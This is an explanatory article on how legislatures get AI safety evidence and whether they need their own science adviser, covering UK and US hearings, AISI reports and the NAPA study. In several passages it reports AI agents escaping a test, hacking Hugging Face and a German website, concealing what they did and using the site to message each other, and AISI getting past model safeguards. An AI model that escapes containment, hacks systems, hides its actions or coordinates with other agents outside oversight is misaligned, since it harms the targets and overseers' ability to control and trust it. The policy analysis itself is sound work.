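# Independent Science Advisers to Legislatures on AI Safety Evidence

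## What a science adviser to a legislature does

A legislative science adviser is a named person who works for a parliament or congress and explains scientific evidence to its members, committees and staff. The adviser also assesses whether an experiment supports a claim based on it, how sure the researchers are, and where other specialists disagree. Most experience with such advice concerns science in general, including energy, medicine and the environment.

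Science advisers to legislatures now also advise on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators are writing rules for AI systems while most of the evidence about the risks comes from the companies that build them, government institutes and a small research community. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for British MPs, defines the term broadly as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI. Rough adds that people in the field still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

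### What legislatures need science for

*New Methods in Creating Transdisciplinary Science Policy Research Agendas*, by Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues, describes legislatures as making laws, debating the issues of the day and scrutinising the executive. Scientific questions arise in all of this work. A member who drafts or amends an AI bill has to specify which systems the law covers, which tests a developer must run and what counts as an incident. A badly chosen threshold can exempt systems that the sponsors meant to cover.

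Legislators need a different kind of help when they scrutinise ministers. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies had to report about such incidents and how confident the Government was that developers were testing their systems robustly before release. Only someone who knows what a robust test looks like can tell whether the minister's reply answers the second question.

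Hearings give legislators only an afternoon to weigh the evidence. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs on 13 October why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies, then questioned officials.

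The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees deciding on research programmes took their advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money".

A science adviser to a legislature serves members with competing aims, whereas a government adviser serves ministers who share a programme and sit at the top of a chain of command. The UK Parliament has 650 MPs and hundreds of peers, most of them in rival parties. Two members may use the same briefing on the same day to argue opposite cases, so the adviser has to write for both. Parliament also has only a few thousand officials, while the Government has several hundred thousand civil servants. The US Congress is the exception, with far more resources than any other national legislature, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators project's *Legislative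 Actors Resources* (2020). Even there, a House member had a personal staff of about 14, perhaps one or two of them legislative specialists.

### Who gives the advice

Experts who present science to legislators differ mainly in whom they work for and for how long. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, was a legislative science adviser for one inquiry. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee appointed him specialist adviser when it studied large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor of Computer Science assists House of Lords committee as specialist advisor*. A government science adviser instead answers to ministers or a president. Dame Angela McLean, for example, was the UK Government's Chief Scientific Adviser when she gave evidence to the same inquiry.

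An assessment office, such as the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, is a standing body that studies science and technology questions for a legislature and publishes reports. Akerlof and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of countries have a dedicated body. A general research service, such as the House of Commons Library, covers any subject members might ask for help with. The Library published Rough's briefing on 12 October 2026.

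An embedded expert joins a member's office or a committee for a limited term. *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 placements for 2026 from TechCongress, a US fellowship programme. One fellow, Elizabeth Merrigan, works on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz. Several others work with the majority or minority staff of a committee, so they serve one party's side of the committee. An expert witness has the briefest role, appearing before a committee at its invitation. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's programme for its October hearing, lists Daniel Kokotajlo on the first panel. He directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

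An adviser can suggest questions to members before a hearing and point out weak answers afterwards. Witnesses can answer only the questions members think to ask, so even a long list of distinguished witnesses does not replace an adviser. Akerlof and colleagues use the academic term "legislative science advice" for the whole system that informs a legislature, including lobbyists and advocacy coalitions, so findings about it may have little to do with a post held by one person.

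### A government adviser before a Lords committee

McLean is the borderline case because she spoke to Parliament but works for ministers. She appeared on 28 November 2023, at the last public hearing of the Lords inquiry, shortly before the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. In the transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chair introduces her as the leading expert advising the Government and says the committee wants to ask about the Government's approach.

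Much of what McLean told the peers was straightforward science advice. Baroness Fraser asked whether the UK had warning indicators for the gravest AI risks, as it does for pandemics. McLean said the UK could not have them yet because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between present systems and a catastrophe. For a pandemic, she could have described each step, starting with the previous day's case of swine flu. She also recommended an appendix on the range of expert opinion, which her office had written before the Government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. She called the appendix "honest brokerage", after Roger Pielke's term for advice that lays out the options without pressing for one.

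McLean was more constrained on policy. When Lord Kamall asked whether the Government had become too focused on risk, she praised the colleagues who had run the summit and said that people in government were keen to balance risks and opportunities. When Baroness Harding asked whether the central risk function the Government had promised existed, McLean did not know and suggested asking the minister. On copyright, she read out text she had already published. But she agreed that regulators needed more money and skills, and said she was not completely happy that the Government was doing enough about election misinformation. She also called for a public information campaign, but said this was her personal opinion and not her office's.

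A committee needs its own adviser to help with technical questions and to notice mistakes in evidence in time for members to ask again. Lord Lipsey asked whether a person skilled at prompting (wording requests to a chatbot) could also tell when the chatbot was making things up. McLean thought not, and referred him to the committee's specialist adviser. She also described one government document as a risk register, and a peer went on to ask whether regulators could understand it. According to a correction added to the transcript, the document was a publication for the summit, and the Government planned an AI risk register for the following year.

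The committee's report of February 2024 found the Government's policy too narrowly focused on safety, according to Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), and did not adopt the Government's own account of the policy's balance. In his published remarks, Wooldridge mentions helping the inquiry with copyright and with open and closed models, so it is unclear how far he shaped the finding on safety.

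### What counts as AI safety evidence

McLean told the peers that the opinions they had encountered varied widely partly because "there is not that much evidence". AI safety evidence means findings on whether AI systems can cause serious harm and whether safeguards work. Different kinds of this evidence support very different conclusions.

| Kind | Who usually produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
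| Capability test | AI companies, government institutes, independent evaluators | Whether a model can do a dangerous task under test conditions |
| Test of safeguards | The same groups, and outside security researchers | How much effort it takes to get past a model's refusals, filters or containment |
| Controlled trial | Universities, institutes, companies | Whether people do a task better with the AI system than without it |
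| Incident report | Companies, victims, investigators, journalists | That a particular failure has happened, and how |
| System card | The company that built the model | What the company tested before release and what it concluded |
| Expert survey | Universities and non-profit research groups | What specialists believe and how far apart they are |
| Forecast | Forecasting groups, researchers, companies | A dated or numerical prediction that later events can prove right or wrong |

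A capability test gives a model a fixed set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and counts the successes. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a different prompt or better tools may bring the ability out. Tests of safeguards have the same limitation. A team that persuades a model to give forbidden help has found a weakness, but if the team gives up after a week, it has learned only that any weakness would take it more than a week to find. These tests don't measure how often people will try to get such help.

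Controlled trials come closest to showing cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI system and compare the two groups, so a large enough difference probably comes from the system. Trials are slow, and the model may be out of date when the results appear. In trials about weapons, researchers have to use a harmless substitute for the real task, so applying the results to the real task requires judgement.

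In 2023, McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that AI did not yet have the equivalent of even the early tests in medicine, where a new drug goes from the test tube to animals and then to very small numbers of people. Devising such tests was the task of the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Rough reports that AISI's main work is now testing new models before and after release, so part of what McLean found missing now exists. The disagreement over how likely the risks are continues.

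Incident reports can show legislators that a failure is possible because it has already happened. In Rough's account of the Hugging Face episode, the agents escaped their testing environment, reached the internet, hacked the company and took steps to conceal what they had done. One incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, though, because nobody has counted the occasions on which similar agents behaved well, and the number of reports depends partly on who is required to make them. Onwurah's question to the minister about reporting requirements was in effect about how much evidence Parliament would see.

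A system card is a document that a company publishes alongside a new model. It is often the only public account of the company's internal tests, and the company chooses which tests to run and how to describe them. McLean told the peers that this part of science had no tradition of reproducibility, in which other researchers repeat an experiment and get the same result. Readers of a system card usually cannot repeat the tests it describes.

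Expert surveys and forecasts provide evidence where no experiment is possible, as with systems that do not exist yet. How much weight they deserve depends on who answered and, for forecasters, on how accurate their earlier predictions were. McLean warned the committee against assuming that industry was on one side of the argument and academics on the other. An adviser who reports that "experts think" something should be able to say which experts, and whether they were relying on test results or extrapolating.

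### Technology assessment and absorptive capacity

No single finding of this sort is enough for a legislature to decide what to do. Technology assessment is a structured study, for decision-makers, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. In the 1972 law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the US Congress asked for "competent, unbiased information" on the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. The OTA served Congress until 1995. Analysts assessing AI agents would start with test results and incident reports, then examine where firms are likely to use agents, who would bear the losses when they fail, and which legal duties might reduce those losses.

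Such a study is useful only to people who can understand it. Absorptive capacity is a term from management research for a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge. For a legislature, it means the ability of members and staff to find, understand and use technical information. Lord Lipsey was right to ask what prompting meant, but the Lords inquiry was already in its twelfth evidence session when he did.

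NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, had approved three AI chat tools for staff but none of the more advanced agent tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry policy group, objected that lawmakers were writing rules for technology that many of them had never used. A spokesperson for the Senate committee that oversees the sergeant at arms replied that the policy protects Senate data. Kovacevich's objection has some merit, but a staffer who uses a coding agent every day learns how it usually behaves and not much about the rare failures that safety law is meant to address.

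Some of the skill carries over from other sciences. McLean told the peers that the civil service needed people who could look at an experiment and say "That will not do". She had recently done so herself with an experiment that had no repeats and a different treatment each time. She did not know that branch of science, but she had spent her career teaching students how experiments work. A good general scientist on a committee's staff could catch the same faults in an AI study, though perhaps not the faults that come from how a particular model was prompted.

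### Posts for AI safety alone

No legislature is known to have a post devoted solely to AI safety, though a small parliament could have made such an appointment with little publicity. The known posts either cover more than AI safety or are outside legislatures. In September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), five US senators and the Senate Banking Committee took on six scientists for a year through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those fellows covered AI as a whole. TechCongress announced a one-time, 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, but its places were in executive agencies rather than Congress.

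American states have mostly turned to temporary groups. *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) compared 16 bills and resolutions from 13 states and territories in the 2025 session. The task forces and councils in these measures generally had a broad remit, including risks, jobs and the government's own use of AI, and no power to make rules. Most were to last 12 to 24 months.

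In Congress, a bipartisan bill of 29 October 2026 would revive OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer members' requests for technical help within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. It would cover technology in general. The bill specifies no funding, and similar bills stalled in earlier Congresses, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

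The closest match to an AI safety post is in government rather than in a legislature. The UK Government appointed Jade Leung Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and Security Advisor to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the US, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that neither a House select panel nor a joint committee on AI had been settled, and that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

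## How AI safety research reaches lawmakers now

Legislators have no AI safety adviser of their own, so they rely on people who have their own reasons for bringing them evidence. Companies want rules they can accept, campaign groups want strict ones, and government institutes work for ministers. A committee can call any witness it likes, but it learns little from those who don't know the subject or aren't free to discuss it.

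### Company briefings and lobbying

Companies know the most about their own models, and they usually decide what to disclose and when. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. According to the Reuters story she quotes, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Lawmakers therefore learned of a serious containment failure from journalists, about four months after it happened.

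Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the Prime Minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A firm can have good reasons to redact, such as security, but an MP who reads the redacted version can't check whether those reasons apply.

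Public records contain little detail about lobbying. In the United States, organisations that lobby Congress file quarterly reports of what they spent and which bills they discussed. A reader can learn from these reports that a firm lobbied the Senate on an AI bill, but not which senators its staff met or which test results they brought. The UK's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants, so a company's own staff can brief a backbench MP without appearing in it.

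Some of what companies tell lawmakers is public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in a November essay, including testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, claims that AI companies, including some that warn AI could destroy humanity, are lobbying governments to stall regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Miotti opposes the companies and may be wrong about any particular one, and the public filings are too sparse to show whether he is right.

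### What companies cite when others can read it

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can send in comments, and the agency has to consider them. Most of these comments are public, so researchers can compare the evidence that companies offer with everyone else's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. It covers 2,664 of an initial 13,698 comments, leaving out those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. The comments all went to regulators in the executive branch, so the study is only indirect evidence of what companies tell Congress.

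The team sorted commenters into six types: businesses, trade associations and coalitions, universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and individuals. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and tested it on about a hundred comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had marked, and about a fifth of the citations it returned were wrong. They then classed each cited source as a research article, a legal source, a government resource or a website, and used regression to compare comments of equal length.

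A university comment of typical length cited nearly ten sources, compared with about four for a business comment. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten firms and nine universities.

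Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which firms gain control of a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. They found little sign of it in comments alone, and their data support this. The evidence is weaker for their other conclusion, that civil society groups are honest brokers, because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses are issue advocates, meaning experts who press for one option. A campaign group can cite forty papers that all support the same position, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't look at how commenters used a citation or which policies those commenters favoured.

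Citation counts also miss the companies' main advantage, which is unpublished results from their own models. Withholding a worrying result leaves a company with less to cite. If a company cites its own system card, the coding scheme would probably class the card as a website, alongside blog posts and news articles.

### Committee hearings and written evidence

This is the most open route because a committee chooses its own witnesses and publishes what they tell it. It can also be fairly quick. Byrne's committee held its hearing on 13 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. It agreed its report on 10 November and published it on 18 November (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

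The MPs identified ten gaps in UK safeguards. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee also learned that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. MPs could have noticed the differences in thresholds only by hearing several companies together.

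Former employees told the committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. As a result, people who still work on the newest models either speak for their employer or stay silent. Former employees know the company as it was when they left, so neither group fairly represents what the staff think.

A committee's remit determines which harms it hears about. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published its own AI report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, after hearing about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Byrne's committee was more concerned with AI agents breaking out of test environments. A member with time for only one report would get a very different idea of the main danger depending on which they read.

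Party also affects which research gets cited, at least in Washington. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks. Only 5% of the papers were cited on both the Democratic and Republican sides. The study covered science in general, so the split may be smaller for AI safety, where party lines are less settled.

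Ministers are often less forthcoming than other witnesses. Byrne, the committee chair, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 16 September about the Government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week. He confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and his explanation of the approach was an enclosed article he had already published in *The Times*.

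The legislative calendar can be another obstacle. Irwin pointed out that the US Senate was in recess when the story of the German website broke on 4 September, and would be for another ten days.

### Campaign groups

Campaigners act faster than committees. Two days after the Senate was due back, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups wrote to its leaders asking for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to pass stricter laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause as well as groups that work only on AI. One of them, FAR.AI, also does safety research, so a senator's staff may meet the same people both as scientists and as campaigners.

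The groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". That complaint is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that it is "clear" that the most advanced systems present substantial catastrophic risks. The groups based that claim on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, neither of which shows how likely a catastrophe is. Campaigners select evidence that supports their demands, and uncertainty is usually the first thing they leave out.

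In the UK, ControlAI, whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 to call for tighter AI regulation. The former defence secretary Lord Browne and the former environment minister Lord Goldsmith were among the leaders, according to City AM. The views of the other thousand or so members are unknown, and those who signed may not be able to explain the evidence. Measuring what Parliament believes and understands about AI risk would require a survey of a representative sample, with questions about the evidence as well as about opinions.

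Ministers have a colleague whose job includes explaining AI to them. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs in November that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he was now "extremely relieved" that he had, because the minister, Narayan, had raised everyone's understanding (presumably that of colleagues in government) far above where it was a few months earlier.

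### The International AI Safety Report

The most carefully reviewed summary of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the drafts, but the writers had the final say.

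The International AI Safety Report is written for policymakers, in practice mainly the governments that nominate its panel and attend the AI summits. It reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. It is a dependable guide for legislators to where researchers agree and disagree. It offers little help with a particular bill because it has to serve dozens of countries with different laws.

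The International AI Safety Report also goes out of date quickly. The first edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was published at the end of January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them. His team has since published shorter updates between editions. Even so, the 2026 edition appeared five months before the Hugging Face attack, so an MP preparing for the October hearing would have found nothing about the attack in it.

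### Government institutes

AISI, which also funds outside research, can test models that legislators never see. But without a law on frontier AI, its access depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, as the Society for Computers and Law notes. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026).

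Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) decide what to publish, and they have sometimes been slow. They began testing in November 2023 and released their first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, only after two years of testing. They hoped to promote a shared understanding among "governments, industry, and the public", but did not mention legislatures in that list.

Delays in publication can leave lawmakers relying on outdated figures. In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, its staff internally estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI published that estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by which time two newer models had substantially exceeded both trends. For about three months,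 a legislator who relied on the Trends Report would therefore have used a doubling time nearly twice as long as the one AISI's staff had calculated.

Ministers' press officers also put their own emphasis on the research. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested for the Trends Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, mentions this in a subordinate clause, and the main clause announces that "huge strides are being made". There was real progress to report, since AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later one, though several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

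### The AISI letter of November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors sent the Prime Minister a four-page letter about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next afternoon, Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs and questions the Prime Minister on behalf of the Commons.

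Byrne asked Burnham about AI-enabled attacks and about AI systems advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham replied that a letter from AISI had come in the day before, and he read out two passages, which appear in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. There was evidence that this was speeding up development, but how far it would go was "highly uncertain". In the second, they said they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

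Burnham promised to publish the letter later that afternoon, so the chairs could not check the passages against the full text as he read them. The Government's page for the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) went online at 15:24. In a passage Burnham did not read out, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. For MPs who had just called for safety evidence before release, that statement was arguably more useful than either passage he read.

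The finding changed slightly each time someone passed it on. After the first passage, Burnham added his own comment that AI building better AI without human involvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript places these words outside the quotation, but a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times attributed them to AISI's letter. LBC misquoted the first passage, changing AISI's evidence that the use of AI "is accelerating development" to evidence that it "is an accelerating development". In 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without the directors' doubt about how far the process would go.

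The chairs also heard the evidence from someone who was using it to argue for his own policy. In the same answer, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and set out four principles for an international agreement, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign during Britain's presidency in 2027. This doesn't make AISI's judgement wrong, and Burnham read out both of its statements of uncertainty when he could have skipped them.

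They also got the companies' views from Burnham, who had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday. According to Byrne, when he asked what Burnham could say about his conversations with the labs, Burnham answered that some people there had become worried and thought intervention was needed. Burnham did not say who had told him this or what they had seen in their own research.

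The public had the whole letter within a day of its arrival because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. A committee report or an international review would have taken longer. MPs can also question AISI without going through the Prime Minister, as they did on 13 October, when AISI appeared alongside senior government officials before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. But Byrne's committee had published its recommendations twelve days before Burnham read out the letter, so its members could not use it. Burnham was the only witness on 30 November, so the chairs had to question a politician about a scientific judgement without the two people who had made it.

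## The argument for an adviser, premise by premise

AISI's letter reached the chairs of the Commons committees within a day, but they had only a politician to explain it to them. Supporters of a legislative science adviser think lawmakers in that position need an expert of their own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Lawmakers lack a usable understanding of the evidence, and not merely documents about it.
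2. The sources they already have do not supply that understanding.
3. A trusted person inside the legislature would supply it.
4. Better understanding changes what the legislature does.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Most of the evidence for the first three comes from work on the US Congress in 2019 and concerns science in general, so it applies to AI safety only by analogy.

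### Too much paper and too few readers

Congress has plenty of documents. In *The Congressional Futures Office*, a Harvard policy brief, Tudor and Warner (2019) report that members and staff opened research products from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) more than 658,300 times in 2017. The country had over 1,800 think tanks, more than twice as many as in 1980, and spending on lobbying grew sixfold in real terms between 1983 and 2013. Meanwhile, Congress cut the staff who might have read this material. Committees lost 35% of their staff between 1985 and 2015, and the two science committees lost 42%. Tudor and Warner conclude that Congress has enough expertise available but lacks the capacity to absorb it.

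Those figures don't prove that anyone understands less, since a staffer with a search engine can do work that once took several people. Asking the users is more direct, and in 2018 Congress ordered a study that did so. The R Street Institute's *Options for Improved Science and Technology Advice for Congress* credits then-Representative Kevin Yoder with starting it. Congress told CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises on how government is run. NAPA had to list the science and technology help available within the legislative branch, assess whether Congress needed a separate body like the old Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and say whether such a body would duplicate existing services.

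Five fellows of the National Academy of Public Administration and a small study team wrote the academy's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019). They interviewed 127 people, including current and former members and staff of Congress, officials from CRS and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), former OTA staff, academics and people from European governments. The team used what users said they wanted to list types of support, then checked which of these the existing agencies provided.

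Few of the 127 interviewees were current users. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, counted 24 current congressional staff and one sitting member, Bill Foster, a former physicist who already wanted OTA back. The team had approached dozens more offices, but some never replied and others said they were too busy. NAPA took the refusals as a further sign that Congress lacks absorptive capacity. That may be right, but an office that saw no need for more science advice would also have declined, so the people who did talk were probably keener on advice than average. The study also had to judge CRS, which held the contract for it, although Congress had given CRS no choice.

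The supporting figures in the NAPA study are suggestive at best. In a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, 81% of senior staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, and only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. But only 206 of the 1,900 people sent the questionnaire answered it. Only 17 of the 535 members of Congress had a professional background related to science and technology policy, and four of those were venture capitalists.

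The main rival explanation is that Congress could act on technology but chooses not to because inaction suits its members. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center mention this view and find it too shallow. It deserves more credit, because members who understand an issue well can still block a bill, and an adviser would make no difference to them.

But gridlock doesn't explain Lord Lipsey's question about prompting, late in the Lords inquiry. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking members who had just voted on an AI bill what the main test results meant. If those on both sides could answer correctly, politics would be the better explanation. Without such a survey, the first premise is plausible, but its support is mostly indirect.

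### What the existing sources leave out

NAPA ended up with six types of support. The table gives its 2019 findings, with an invented AI safety request for each.

| Type of support | Time needed | Position in 2019 | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | An hour to three weeks | CRS generally met the need | What is a system card? |
| Networking | Continuous | Modest gap | Who has tried to break safeguards like these? |
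| Consultation | Continuous | Modest gap, though CRS did some | Would our definition of an incident cover the Hugging Face attack? |
| Short to medium-term report | One to twelve months | Modest gap | How do companies set their safety thresholds? |
| Technology assessment | One to two years | GAO generally met the need | What will AI agents do to the security of hospitals? |
| Horizon scan | Six to eighteen months | Gap, as no agency had the job | What might models be able to do by the next election? |

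These findings are too weak to establish the second premise. NAPA thought Congress already had two of the six, and it used "modest gap" to mean only that users wanted more, as people usually do when a service is free.

The argument gets more support from the panel's conclusion that improving what Congress receives would not be enough, because success would also depend on whether Congress could absorb it. McCord (2019), a member of the panel, repeated this to the House science committee that December in *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*. A committee can have an excellent report but no one who knows which page bears on the clause in dispute.

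The gaps matter more for AI safety than for most sciences. A technology assessment takes one to two years, but AISI's published figure for the growth of AI's cyber skills was out of date within months. NAPA's interviewees found horizon scans the least urgent type of support, but these scans are close to central in AI safety because many of the harms that worry researchers involve systems nobody has built yet.

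Tudor and Warner are more critical of the agencies. They say CRS staff work almost entirely from written sources and don't actively consult outside experts, which is a handicap in a field where much of the knowledge is unpublished. GAO mostly reviews how programmes have performed, and only 14 of its 633 reports in 2018 were explicitly about science and technology. One Senate staffer working on facial recognition had persuaded GAO to begin a study, but was doing their own research in the meantime because GAO would need at least six to eight months just to assemble the team.

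The National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, are slower still. Congress has to order a study by law and pay for it through a federal agency, and arranging the contract alone can take a year. The Academies' committees also work by consensus, so they tend to choose narrow questions that experts can agree on. Experts might agree on very little about how likely AI is to escape human control.

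The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) has a better opinion of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal 2018. Members of Congress ask CRS, for example, how they might regulate a large technology company, or what would follow from a particular approach. Tudor and Warner call CRS's work reportorial rather than analytical. Both may be right, because CRS puts its analysis in private memos. Confidentiality also limited what NAPA could examine, so its favourable judgement rests partly on what CRS and its clients said.

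If the agencies fall short, Congress could enlarge them instead of appointing an adviser. GAO set up a science and technology team in January 2019 and planned to reach 70 staff that year and double that number within another two or three years, so the gap that NAPA found in 2019 may have closed since. NAPA recommended expanding the agencies and also adding an adviser's office to help Congress use their work. That seems right in principle, but the two overlap. A CRS analyst who worked with a committee from the first draft of an AI bill to the last vote would effectively be a legislative science adviser. The second premise therefore supports the adviser's function better than it supports a new post.

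### Whether one trusted person could supply it

Much of the case for placing an adviser inside the legislature is that the adviser would know what members need. Tudor and Warner quote a member who told researchers that the analysis Congress receives does not "address what I need addressed, even if it's objectively good". An adviser who has sat through the committee's arguments knows which technical question is holding up a vote.

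Several of NAPA's interviewees wanted something like the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff work on tax bills at every stage, helping to draft proposals and estimating how much revenue they would raise. It's a good precedent for putting technical people inside the drafting process. But the committee has a whole staff, and AI safety has no number comparable to the revenue estimates that members need to write a tax bill.

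Members and staff also told NAPA that they wanted firm "you need to do this" recommendations. To remain an honest broker, an adviser has to refuse, which will disappoint some of the people who wanted the post.

A single adviser would have gaps in expertise, because AI safety includes software security, biology, the statistics of model testing and a fair amount of law, and nobody is expert in all of it. The volume of work could also be a problem. If one in a hundred of the requests that CRS received in 2018 had concerned AI safety, a single adviser would have faced about 630 a year, or two or three every working day. The adviser could manage that many quick questions but would have little time to read a bill closely.

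But the adviser doesn't have to know every answer. Part of the job is knowing who does, and spotting a badly designed study, as McLean did with an experiment outside her own field. NAPA's interviewees asked for this kind of help when they said they wanted a standing roster of experts. An adviser who depends on a network of contacts may absorb its opinions, and that risk is greater in AI safety because the community is small. McCord told the House committee that every major committee should have at least one science and technology adviser, so even the panel that proposed a central post didn't expect one person to be enough.

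Parties may prefer to choose their own experts. In April 2026, Republican leaders of the House science committee criticised the National Academies over a report that called mainstream climate science "beyond scientific dispute". Brian Babin, the committee's chair, had questions about the "composition, objectivity, and funding" of the group that wrote the report (Guillén, 2026, *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*). Congress chartered the Academies in 1863 to give scientific advice, so a long record doesn't protect an adviser from such criticism when its findings contradict a party's position. Tudor and Warner add that expertise can intensify conflict over prominent, politicised subjects.

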